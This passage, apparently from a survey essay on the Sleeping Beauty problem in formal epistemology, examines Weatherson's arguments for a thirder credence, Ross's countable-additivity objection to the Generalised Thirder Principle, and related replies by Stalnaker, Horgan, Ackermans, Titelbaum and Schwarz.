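Weatherson's second objection is that the reasoning about Ugly proves too much. He had already criticised similar reasoning by Elga in 2005 for its tendency to violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Jacob Ross argued in 2010 that many arguments for one third have the same defect. Ross considered a whole class of problems in which a random process determines how many times Beauty wakes, and she cannot tell the awakenings apart. He derived from the usual arguments what he called the Generalised Thirder Principle. On first waking, Beauty's credence in each hypothesis about the process should be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of awakenings it brings. For hypotheses i and j, with chances Ch and numbers of awakenings N,

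Cr(i) / Cr(j) = (N(i) × Ch(i)) / (N(j) × Ch(j))

In the original puzzle, the products are 1/2 for heads and 1 for tails, so the credence in heads is 1/3. In *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*, Weatherson (2013) gives an example with one awakening after heads and three after tails, where the principle requires a credence of 1/4 in heads.

In the argument from Ugly, Ugly wakes on every day that Beauty might, D days in all. He gives each hypothesis i a credence equal to its chance, Ch(i), and divides it equally among the days, so each day gets Ch(i)/D. Beauty starts from the same credences and then rules out the days on which she would be asleep. If hypothesis i is true, she is awake on N(i) days, so it keeps a credence of N(i) × Ch(i)/D. D is the same for every hypothesis, so after she conditionalises, her credences are proportional to N(i) × Ch(i), as the principle requires.

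Suppose the process selects a whole number n, starting from 1, with chance 1/2ⁿ, and that Beauty wakes 2ⁿ times. The products 1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8 and so on all equal 1. The principle therefore requires her to have the same credence in each of infinitely many hypotheses. By countable additivity, these credences must add up to 1. If each is zero, their sum is zero, and if each is the same positive number, their sum is infinite.

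A defender of equal quarters might reply that Ugly should divide his credence equally only when there are finitely many days, but this restriction is not enough to avoid Ross's conclusion. Ross's example has no last possible day, so Ugly would have to divide his credence in each hypothesis equally among infinitely many days, which already violates countable additivity. Ross can also reach the principle by requiring equal credence only among the awakenings that a single hypothesis brings, when there are finitely many of them. Each n brings only 2ⁿ awakenings, so this requirement still applies.

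Weatherson considers the conflict a serious problem for the principle. Ross keeps both the principle and countable additivity, and concludes that Beauty faces a rational dilemma, in which she can't be fully rational whatever she does. Russell doubts that the example has definite probabilities. In his own version of the puzzle, Russell defends probabilities of one quarter each as a convention for reading such stories, like the assumption that each of Monty Hall's doors is equally likely to hide the prize. In Ross's example, the convention of treating possibilities equally conflicts with the convention that probabilities are coherent, and nothing in the story determines which to give up.

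Another option is to give up countable additivity. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, recalls that Bruno de Finetti rejected it because it rules out a lottery with infinitely many tickets, each equally likely to win. Someone who agrees with de Finetti has no reason to object to equal credences in Ross's example either.

*To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings*, a reply to Ross, defends the thirder view without giving up countable additivity. It argues that the two conflict only when the expected number of awakenings is infinite. In Ross's example, this number is the sum of all the products, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. When the sum is finite, Beauty can divide each product by it to get credences that add up to 1. No one could carry out Ross's experiment in a world where people face a steady risk of dying.

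The paper also argues that the principle is not to blame for the dilemma that Ross found, because infinite expectations cause trouble for rational choice whether or not one accepts the principle. Suppose Beauty finds the awakenings mildly unpleasant, and two groups of scientists have each drawn a number of awakenings for her by Ross's method. She has picked the first group. A judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to the second, and she accepts, having no reason to prefer either number. The first group then reveals its number, which is finite. The expected number from the second group is still infinite after halving, so she would accept four times the halved sentence to switch back, and would end up with twice her original sentence.

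This reply seems to me to weaken the objection considerably.

It shows that the principle is consistent whenever the expected number of awakenings is finite, which includes the original puzzle. But consistency does not make it correct to give each possibility a probability of one quarter, so Weatherson's first objection still stands. Ugly may have no reason to favour any possibility and also no reason to treat them all alike.

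### Later arguments with the same step

Other thirders have also started by assigning a probability of 1/4 to each of four possibilities, but without using Stalnaker's framework. In *Synchronic bayesian updating and the sleeping beauty problem*, Horgan (2008) has Beauty set aside part of what she knows and assign a "preliminary probability" of 1/4 to the statement that today is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. She then updates on the information she set aside. Joel Pust objected that the preliminary probability is zero, because Beauty could never have evidence while that statement was true. Horgan replied that this is irrelevant, since the information she kept still supports the statement to degree 1/4.

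Pust (2013) argued in *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge* that the most plausible account of evidential support contradicts essential parts of Horgan's argument, whichever of the three main theories of thoughts about "now" one adopts. Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, gave a new argument for one third, based on a more general updating rule, which they say avoids Pust's earlier objections.

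Stalnaker's recalibration raises much the same worry as Horgan's preliminary probability, because Beauty is never both able to think about "H and not-M" and required to take it seriously at the same time. Ugly does take the corresponding possibility seriously, but he is in a different experiment.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supplies such a moment by giving Beauty a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday morning, before the experimenters might wake her. In the dream she reasons well but does not know which day it is. She dreams however the coin lands, so her credence in heads is still 1/2, and part of it goes to Tuesday-and-heads. Her credence in Monday-and-heads is therefore less than 1/2. Call it y. When the experimenters wake her, she rules out Tuesday-and-heads, and her credence in heads becomes

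y / (y + 1/2)

This is less than 1/2 whenever y is less than 1/2. So to refute Lewis, Ackermans needs only some positive credence in Tuesday-and-heads during the dream, not equal quarters. To reach one third, he also assumes that the two days are equally likely and independent of the coin, so that y = 1/4. He supports the first assumption with Elga's restricted principle of indifference. An earlier version of the argument, in Ackermans's *Sleeping Beauty* (2024), also lists the principle of indifference among its steps. Weatherson's objection to equal quarters for Ugly would apply to the added assumptions, but not to the argument against Lewis.

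Ackermans notes the similarity to Horgan's argument and says that his own argument avoids Pust's objection, because Beauty updates on credences that she actually had. A halfer could still object that she can learn in the dream that she is being woken, but never that she is not. Ackermans replies with another case. Someone who does not know which day of June it is tosses a coin, knowing that heads will kill him unless it is 1 June. If he survives, he should be nearly certain that the coin landed tails. Conditionalisation lowers his credence in heads to 1/31, although he could never have learned that he had died. The rule needed to defend Lewis's view would leave his credence in heads at 1/2.

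A halfer can also say that a Beauty who dreams is not the Beauty of the original puzzle. Ackermans answers that her memory of the dream is not evidence about the coin, so her credence on waking should be the same with or without that memory. But he acknowledges that a halfer can deny that evidence alone determines which credences are rational.

His argument also works only if the experimenters erase Beauty's memory of the Monday awakening after heads as well as after tails. Weatherson changed this detail, so that they erase it only after tails. In his version, a Beauty who dreamed on Tuesday after heads would remember Monday, and a Beauty with no such memory could rule out Tuesday-and-heads while still asleep. The dream therefore cannot justify assigning a credence of one quarter to each possibility. Ackermans makes this point about a version of the puzzle used by Schwarz, which has the same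 feature.

### Stalnaker's replies

Stalnaker answered Weatherson and two other critics in "Responses to Stoljar, Weatherson and Boghossian", which *Philosophical Studies* published online on 2 September 2010. He returned to the puzzle in *Another Attempt to Put Sleeping Beauty to Rest*, which cites the responses even though it appeared in a volume dated 2009. He proposed a setup there that was "only subtly different from the standard formulation", though he thought the difference important. In a footnote he listed three of his earlier publications on the problem, including the reply to Weatherson, and thanked Briggs and Titelbaum for their comments. He did not believe the new paper had put the problem to rest either, and expected to discuss it again.

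## Weatherson's own argument for one third, and its repair after Ross's objection, 2011 to 2025

Weatherson rejected the argument from Sleeping Ugly but not its conclusion, so he needed another argument for one third. His own places two conditions on Beauty's credences once she is awake, and together they fix her credence in heads at one third. It does not include a rule for how she should recalibrate.

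### The two premises

The first condition, the Wednesday premise, is that Beauty should be as confident of Monday-and-heads as of Tuesday-and-tails. The second, the Monday premise, is that she should be as confident of Monday-and-heads as of Monday-and-tails. In symbols:

Wednesday premise: Cr(M and H) = Cr(not-M and not-H)

Monday premise: Cr(M and H) = Cr(M and not-H)

Only these three possibilities are open to her, so each gets credence 1/3, and heads is true in one of them.

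Elga had also argued for the Monday premise, but he combined it with a principle of indifference between the two tails awakenings. Weatherson derives their equal probability from his premises without comparing them directly, which matters because he blames indifference principles for the conflict with countable additivity. The result would also give Stalnaker the recalibration he wanted. If recalibrating leaves heads at 1/2, Beauty can end up with three equal credences only if she started with 1/4 in each of the four cells.

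The Wednesday premise comes from Weatherson's comparison with Monty Hall. He thinks Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 again on Wednesday, once she has ruled out that *a* was Monday-and-tails. Conditionalisation gives that result only if she gave the two remaining possibilities equal credence while undergoing *a*.

For the Monday premise, Weatherson imagines a time traveller who visits Beauty on Sunday night with a film of her waking on Monday, and tells her when he took it. She can now think about *a* and knows that it is on Monday. This doesn't seem to affect her credence in heads, which should still be 1/2. Overnight she forgets the visit, so on Monday she is in the same position as in the original puzzle.

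The only relevant change, according to Weatherson, is that she has lost the information that *a* is on Monday. He treats losing information as conditionalisation in reverse. If someone loses the information E, then for any claim A,

Cr_before(A) = Cr_after(A | E)

Someone who sees that a playing card is red, for example, has credence 1/2 that it is a heart. If she forgets the colour, her credence that it is a heart, conditional on its being red, should still be 1/2. Similarly, when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads, conditional on *a* being on Monday, should be 1/2, which is equivalent to the Monday premise.

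### Why Tuesday stays open

This argument works only for Monday. If Beauty wakes on Tuesday, her credences concern a different awakening, which the traveller did not film, so nothing supports the Monday premise. The Wednesday premise alone allows any credence in heads from 0 to 1/2, depending on how much credence she gives to Monday-and-tails.

Weatherson gives two answers to the objection that Beauty cannot distinguish the two awakenings and so should have the same credences in both. He doubts that they are indistinguishable, because she knows different propositions on the two days. He also denies that indistinguishable situations always call for the same credences, since having the same credences is a symmetric and transitive relation and being indistinguishable is neither. Symmetry fails in Williamson's three-state model, where someone in s1 cannot rule out being in s2, but someone in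 s2 can rule out being in s1. Transitivity fails in a row of paint samples, where each sample may look just like the next although the first and last look different. If looking alike required the same credences, the first and last samples would require them too.

These points show only that the inference is unreliable. They give no reason to think that Beauty's credences should differ, and Weatherson leaves open whether there is one correct credence for Tuesday.

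Russell describes a way they could differ, but in the other direction. Suppose a person's evidence includes whatever she genuinely remembers. On Monday, Beauty may remember that yesterday was Sunday. This entails that it is Monday, and so supports credence 1/2 in heads. On Tuesday her apparent memory is false, so she lacks this evidence, and the rest of her evidence supports 1/3. Russell does not decide whether the threat of tampering destroys her memory on Monday. If it does not, the Wednesday premise fails on Monday, because she should give Tuesday-and-tails no credence.

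### Ross's objection

Weatherson said that his argument did not support the Generalised Thirder Principle, on which credence in a hypothesis is proportional to its chance times the number of awakenings it brings. Ross (2012), in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity*, argued that Weatherson's attempt to reconcile one third with countable additivity failed. According to Weatherson, the objection is that the time traveller example proves too much, because the traveller can choose which awakening to film.

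Weatherson later explained this with an example called Three-Day Sleeping Beauty. Beauty wakes only on Monday if the coin lands heads, and on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday if it lands tails. The game ends on Thursday. The Generalised Thirder Principle gives heads a credence of 1/4 in this case.

Suppose the traveller films the Monday awakening after heads or the Tuesday awakening after tails, and explains this to Beauty. If the film still leaves her credence in heads at 1/2, reverse conditionalisation requires her to give Monday-and-heads and Tuesday-and-tails equal credence when she wakes. If the traveller instead films the Wednesday awakening after tails, the same reasoning requires equal credence in Monday-and-heads and Wednesday-and-tails. Together with Weatherson's original film, these cases give all four possibilities equal credence, so her credence in heads is 1/4.

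In general, the method implies that for any hypotheses i and j, and any awakening k that j brings,

Cr(first awakening, i) / Cr(awakening k, j) = Ch(i) / Ch(j)

Each of the N(j) awakenings under j then gets a credence proportional to j's chance, so the credence in j itself is proportional to N(j) × Ch(j), as the principle requires. Ross took the failure of Weatherson's argument as further inductive evidence that every argument for one third leads to the principle.

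### Four times on Sunday

Weatherson's reply went online in October 2011, although the journal volume is dated 2013. He argued that the film supports neither the Generalised Thirder Principle nor the Monday premise, and in that sense he agreed that it supports one as well as the other. He wrote that the argument "hopelessly equivocates" on the phrase "on Sunday".

To show this, Weatherson retells the story with more steps. The traveller shows Beauty the film, tells her that it is of Monday, and then erases her memory of being told this, but not her memory of the film. The argument requires a time on Sunday when Beauty can think about *a* in the same way she will on Monday and when her credence in heads should clearly be 1/2.

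| Time on Sunday | Can she think about *a*? | Can the argument assume credence 1/2 in heads? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the traveller arrives | No | Yes |
| After she sees the film | Arguably | No, this is close to the halfer's answer |
| After he tells her it is of Monday | Arguably | No, this is close to the Monday premise |
| After he erases what he told her | Arguably | No, this is close to the halfer's answer |

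After seeing the film, Beauty can think about *a* without knowing its day, as she can when she wakes. Insisting on 1/2 at that point more or less sides with the halfer. Lewis would say that her credence in heads should be 2/3 once she knows that *a* is on Monday, so assuming 1/2 at that stage takes for granted what he and Elga disputed. She also cannot simply set her credence to the coin's chance, because a visitor from the future is a standard source of inadmissible evidence.

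Ross's version fails in the same way. It requires Beauty to have thoughts that she can have only after the film, with a credence that is secure only before it. Ross attributed these assumptions to Weatherson without endorsing them, and Weatherson accepted that the attribution was fair.

### First Day and Last Day

Weatherson withdrew the film argument but kept both premises, which he now derived from two more general principles:

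- **First Day:** when Beauty first wakes, her credence in each hypothesis, conditional on this being her first awakening, should equal its chance.
- **Last Day:** when Beauty first wakes, her credence in each hypothesis, conditional on this being her last awakening, should equal its chance.

Both apply only if every hypothesis brings at least one awakening, and First Day also requires that some hypothesis brings exactly one. In the original puzzle, First Day gives the Monday premise and Last Day gives the Wednesday premise. (Anyone checking the algebra should know that the archived 2013 text misprints the second of its numbered equations and mixes up later references to the second and third. Weatherson's penultimate draft has both right. The 2011 paper also once names the first premise where it means the second.)

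The two principles do not imply the Generalised Thirder Principle, as these credences for Three-Day Sleeping Beauty show:

| Coin | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/5 | asleep | asleep |
| Tails | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

On Monday, heads and tails are equally likely, so First Day holds. The last awakening is on Monday after heads and on Wednesday after tails. These two possibilities also have equal credence, so Last Day holds. But the credence in heads is 1/5, not 1/4.

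Most thirders argue that Beauty should give Monday-and-heads and Monday-and-tails equal credence, and that she should divide her credence in tails equally among its awakenings. Weatherson keeps the first principle but replaces the second with one that gives equal credence to the last awakening after heads and the last awakening after tails. In the original puzzle, every awakening is a first or a last one, so these two principles fix all her credences. In the three-day case, they leave open her credence in Tuesday-and-tails. If that credence is m, each of the other three possibilities gets (1 − m)/3, so her credence in heads can be anything from 0 to 1/3. Weatherson gives no reason for choosing m = 2/5, but he only needs it to be consistent with his principles. A thirder who wants a definite answer needs a further principle about middle awakenings, and treating them like the others makes her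 credence in heads 1/4 again.

### Senses and the last awakening

The argument for Last Day is a more careful version of the one about Wednesday. After the game, Beauty thinks back to her last awakening and learns that it was on Monday if the coin landed heads and on Tuesday if it landed tails. This is simple conditionalisation only if her thought about "that awakening" has the same content as her earlier thought about "this awakening".

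Weatherson had described such contents in terms of haecceities, but by 2013 he thought this was misleading at best. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so they intuitively have the same haecceity, yet someone can wonder whether Hesperus is Phosphorus. He now spoke of something like Gottlob Frege's senses, which are ways of thinking about a thing. Beauty wonders whether two senses, TODAY and MONDAY, pick out the same day. Her credences can change because she learns something or because she acquires a new sense. This makes the film argument harder to defend, because the film has to give her the same way of thinking about *a* that she will have on waking. The Wednesday argument relies on a weaker assumption, because it is more plausible that remembering an awakening preserves an earlier thought than that watching a film anticipates a later one.

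The argument also has a gap, which Weatherson admits in a footnote. After tails, Beauty's last awakening is on Tuesday, so the argument applies to her Monday credences only if the coin landed heads. He finds it plausible that her Monday credences should not depend on how the coin landed, but says he has no argument against someone who disagrees.

Tossing the coin on Monday night would help the argument, because Beauty and her history would then be the same on Monday morning however the coin will land, and it is hard to see how what she ought to believe could differ. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, also argues that rational norms cannot depend on the unknown result of a coin toss. If they could, the best way for Beauty to update after heads would be to wake up certain of heads, and she would be right only by luck.

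### A coin tossed on Monday night

Weatherson's first new argument for First Day also uses a late toss. Suppose Beauty knows that the experimenters will toss the coin on Monday night. Then, conditional on its being Monday, she knows that the chance of heads is 1/2. The Principal Principle, which ties credence to known chance, therefore requires her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday to be 1/2, unless she has inadmissible evidence.

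Weatherson's argument is close to Elga's, but it doesn't require anyone to tell Beauty what day it is. Halpern had objected that the possibility of being told makes the awakenings distinguishable and undermines Elga's indifference between the two tails days. Weatherson wasn't sure that Halpern was right, but his version avoids the issue. His argument does not extend to later awakenings. Beauty wakes on Tuesday only if the coin has already landed tails, so the chance of heads is no longer 1/2 when she wakes.

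A follower of Lewis will say that Beauty does have inadmissible evidence, since Lewis thought that "it is Monday" was itself inadmissible. Weatherson replies that, if it is Monday, whether the coin lands heads depends on an event that has not yet happened and from which Beauty is causally isolated. This reply is persuasive, but it adds little to what Elga had already said against Lewis.

Titelbaum offers support that does not depend on admissibility. He compares Sunday night with Monday night, after Beauty has learned the day. At both times she can replace "today" with the name of the day, which leaves only claims whose truth value does not change over time. She loses no certainty about those claims and learns nothing new about them, so her credence in heads on Monday night should equal her credence on Sunday. A halfer would have to reject Titelbaum's updating framework, not just his view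 of inadmissible evidence.

### Coloured rooms

The second argument starts from Sunday. Everyone agrees that Beauty has no inadmissible evidence then. She cannot yet think "this awakening is on Monday", so Weatherson adapts a case of Titelbaum's to give her an equivalent thought. Beauty knows that each awakening will be in a room of a different bright colour. Monday's room is red, but she does not know this.

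Consider two claims that she can think about on Sunday:

- RE: one of her awakenings will be in a red room.
- RM: her Monday awakening will be in a red room.

RE is evidence for tails, because more awakenings give red more chances to appear. RM is not, because she wakes on Monday in a room of some colour however the coin lands. Her Sunday credence in heads conditional on RM should therefore be 1/2. On Monday she sees red walls and learns RE. RM entails RE, so conditionalising on RE cannot change her credence in heads conditional on RM. Now that she sees the red walls, RM is equivalent to "this awakening is on Monday", so the Monday premise follows.

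The argument assumes that "this awakening is on Monday" has the same content as the thought Beauty had on Sunday about the awakening in a red room. Weatherson supports this with an idea from Robin Jeshion. On Sunday, Beauty could name the awakening in a red room "Bluey", knowing that there may be no such awakening, and wonder whether Bluey will be on Monday. When she sees the red walls, she can say "This is Bluey", and the thoughts then seem interchangeable. Weatherson acknowledges that a full defence would require a theory of mental content that he does not have.

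He expects most critics to object instead that the colours change the problem. He replies that only someone who thinks evidence consists of how things appear should care whether the awakenings look different. Titelbaum replies more directly, using a version in which a die decides whether Beauty will see a red paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, or the reverse. If seeing either colour would make her credence in heads 1/3, it should already be 1/3 after she wakes but before she sees the paper.

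Halpern's updating rule gives Beauty a credence in heads of 1/2 in the original puzzle but 1/3 in the version with coloured papers. Titelbaum objects that any trivial detail, such as a fly buzzing into the room, would then lower her credence in heads. Schwarz avoids this by keeping her credence at 1/2 in the coloured version too, so he rejects the simple conditionalisation that both Titelbaum and Weatherson use.

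Weatherson says that neither of his new arguments leads to the Generalised Thirder Principle. This is doubtful for the coloured rooms. Take Three-Day Sleeping Beauty, and suppose that the experimenters assign three colours to the three days at random. If the coin lands tails, Beauty is certain to see red at some point, and if it lands heads, she has a 1/3 chance. When she sees red, her credence in heads becomes

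(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4

The principle gives this value. Weatherson could reply that he only uses her credence conditional on Monday, which is 1/2 however the experimenters assign the colours, as long as Monday's colour is independent of the coin. The value of 1/4 requires each colour to be equally likely on each day. But this condition also stops the colour from being a clue to the day, so it makes the coloured case most like the original. If adding the colours is harmless, it is difficult to accept the result about Monday and ignore the other result. The Principal Principle argument does not have this problem.

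### The credence on Wednesday

The Wednesday premise requires Beauty's credence in heads on Wednesday to be 1/2. Weatherson considered deriving this from the Principal Principle, but thought her memory of the last awakening might be inadmissible evidence. He also declined to use Reflection, since arguments from it tend to give odd results in this puzzle. He relied instead on the intuition that 1/2 is clearly right.

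Schwarz writes in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* that he found the question surprisingly hard when Kenny Easwaran put it to him after a talk in 2009. Schwarz is a halfer, and he compares Beauty to a man called Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday. A teleporter destroys Fred and recreates him on a moon called Monday. If a coin lands tails, the teleporter also creates a second copy on a moon called Tuesday. The following night, if the coin landed heads, the Monday copy travels on to a moon called Wednesday. If it landed tails, the Tuesday copy travels there and the Monday copy is destroyed.

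When Fred first wakes, Schwarz gives him Lewis's credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If he wakes again, he can rule out Monday-and-tails, so his credence in heads rises to 2/3. Schwarz thinks this is probably right for Fred, who might have died if the coin landed tails, but Beauty was always going to wake on Wednesday.

He therefore asks what credence Beauty should plan to have when she next wakes. If it is Monday and the coin lands tails, her plan has no effect, because the experimenters will reset her beliefs. Her plan is thus like a $1 bet on heads that returns her stake if it is Monday and the coin lands tails. With Lewis's credences, she should pay up to two thirds of a dollar for that bet, which again suggests a credence of 2/3. But she can expect to make the same plan on Tuesday, when it will have an effect. Whatever she plans will be her credence on Wednesday, and she is 50% confident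 that the coin landed heads, so planning for 1/2 gives the best expected accuracy. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which counts a choice as evidence about what one does elsewhere. Schwarz suspects that causal decision theory, which counts only a choice's effects, also gives 1/2, but he isn't sure how to prove it.

A halfer can agree with Weatherson about Wednesday without accepting the Wednesday premise. Schwarz's Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads both on waking and on Wednesday, because she does not simply conditionalise on having left Monday-and-tails behind. The dispute is then about how she should update her credence between waking and Wednesday. On Stalnaker's account, she has to conditionalise, because she has ruled out a world.

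In his 2025 paper, Schwarz explains why he starts from Lewis's credences. He looks for the update from Sunday that would make Beauty's beliefs most accurate in expectation. After tails, she will have the resulting credences twice, so he gives each tails awakening half the weight of the heads awakening. The best credences are then 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each tails awakening. If he added up the accuracy of the two tails awakenings instead of averaging it, the best credence in heads would be 1/3. Adding would make Fred more confident of tails merely because tails makes more copies of him, so Schwarz rejects it. The same reasoning would favour any theory on which people constantly split in two.

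Schwarz nevertheless accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. He thinks the norms for updating conflict here with the norms for following one's present evidence, because the possible memory loss prevents her from updating as she ideally would. Conditional on its being Monday, the evidence supports heads to degree 1/2, in line with First Day, but his updating rule gives 2/3.

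Weatherson assumed in 2011 that the two kinds of consideration must agree, which Schwarz denies. But Schwarz's calculation also assumes that Beauty has the same credences on Monday and Tuesday. On Stalnaker's account, "It is Monday" expresses a different proposition on each day, which is why Weatherson left her Tuesday credence open. Someone who accepts that account would have to say how to compare the accuracy of credences in different propositions before averaging them.
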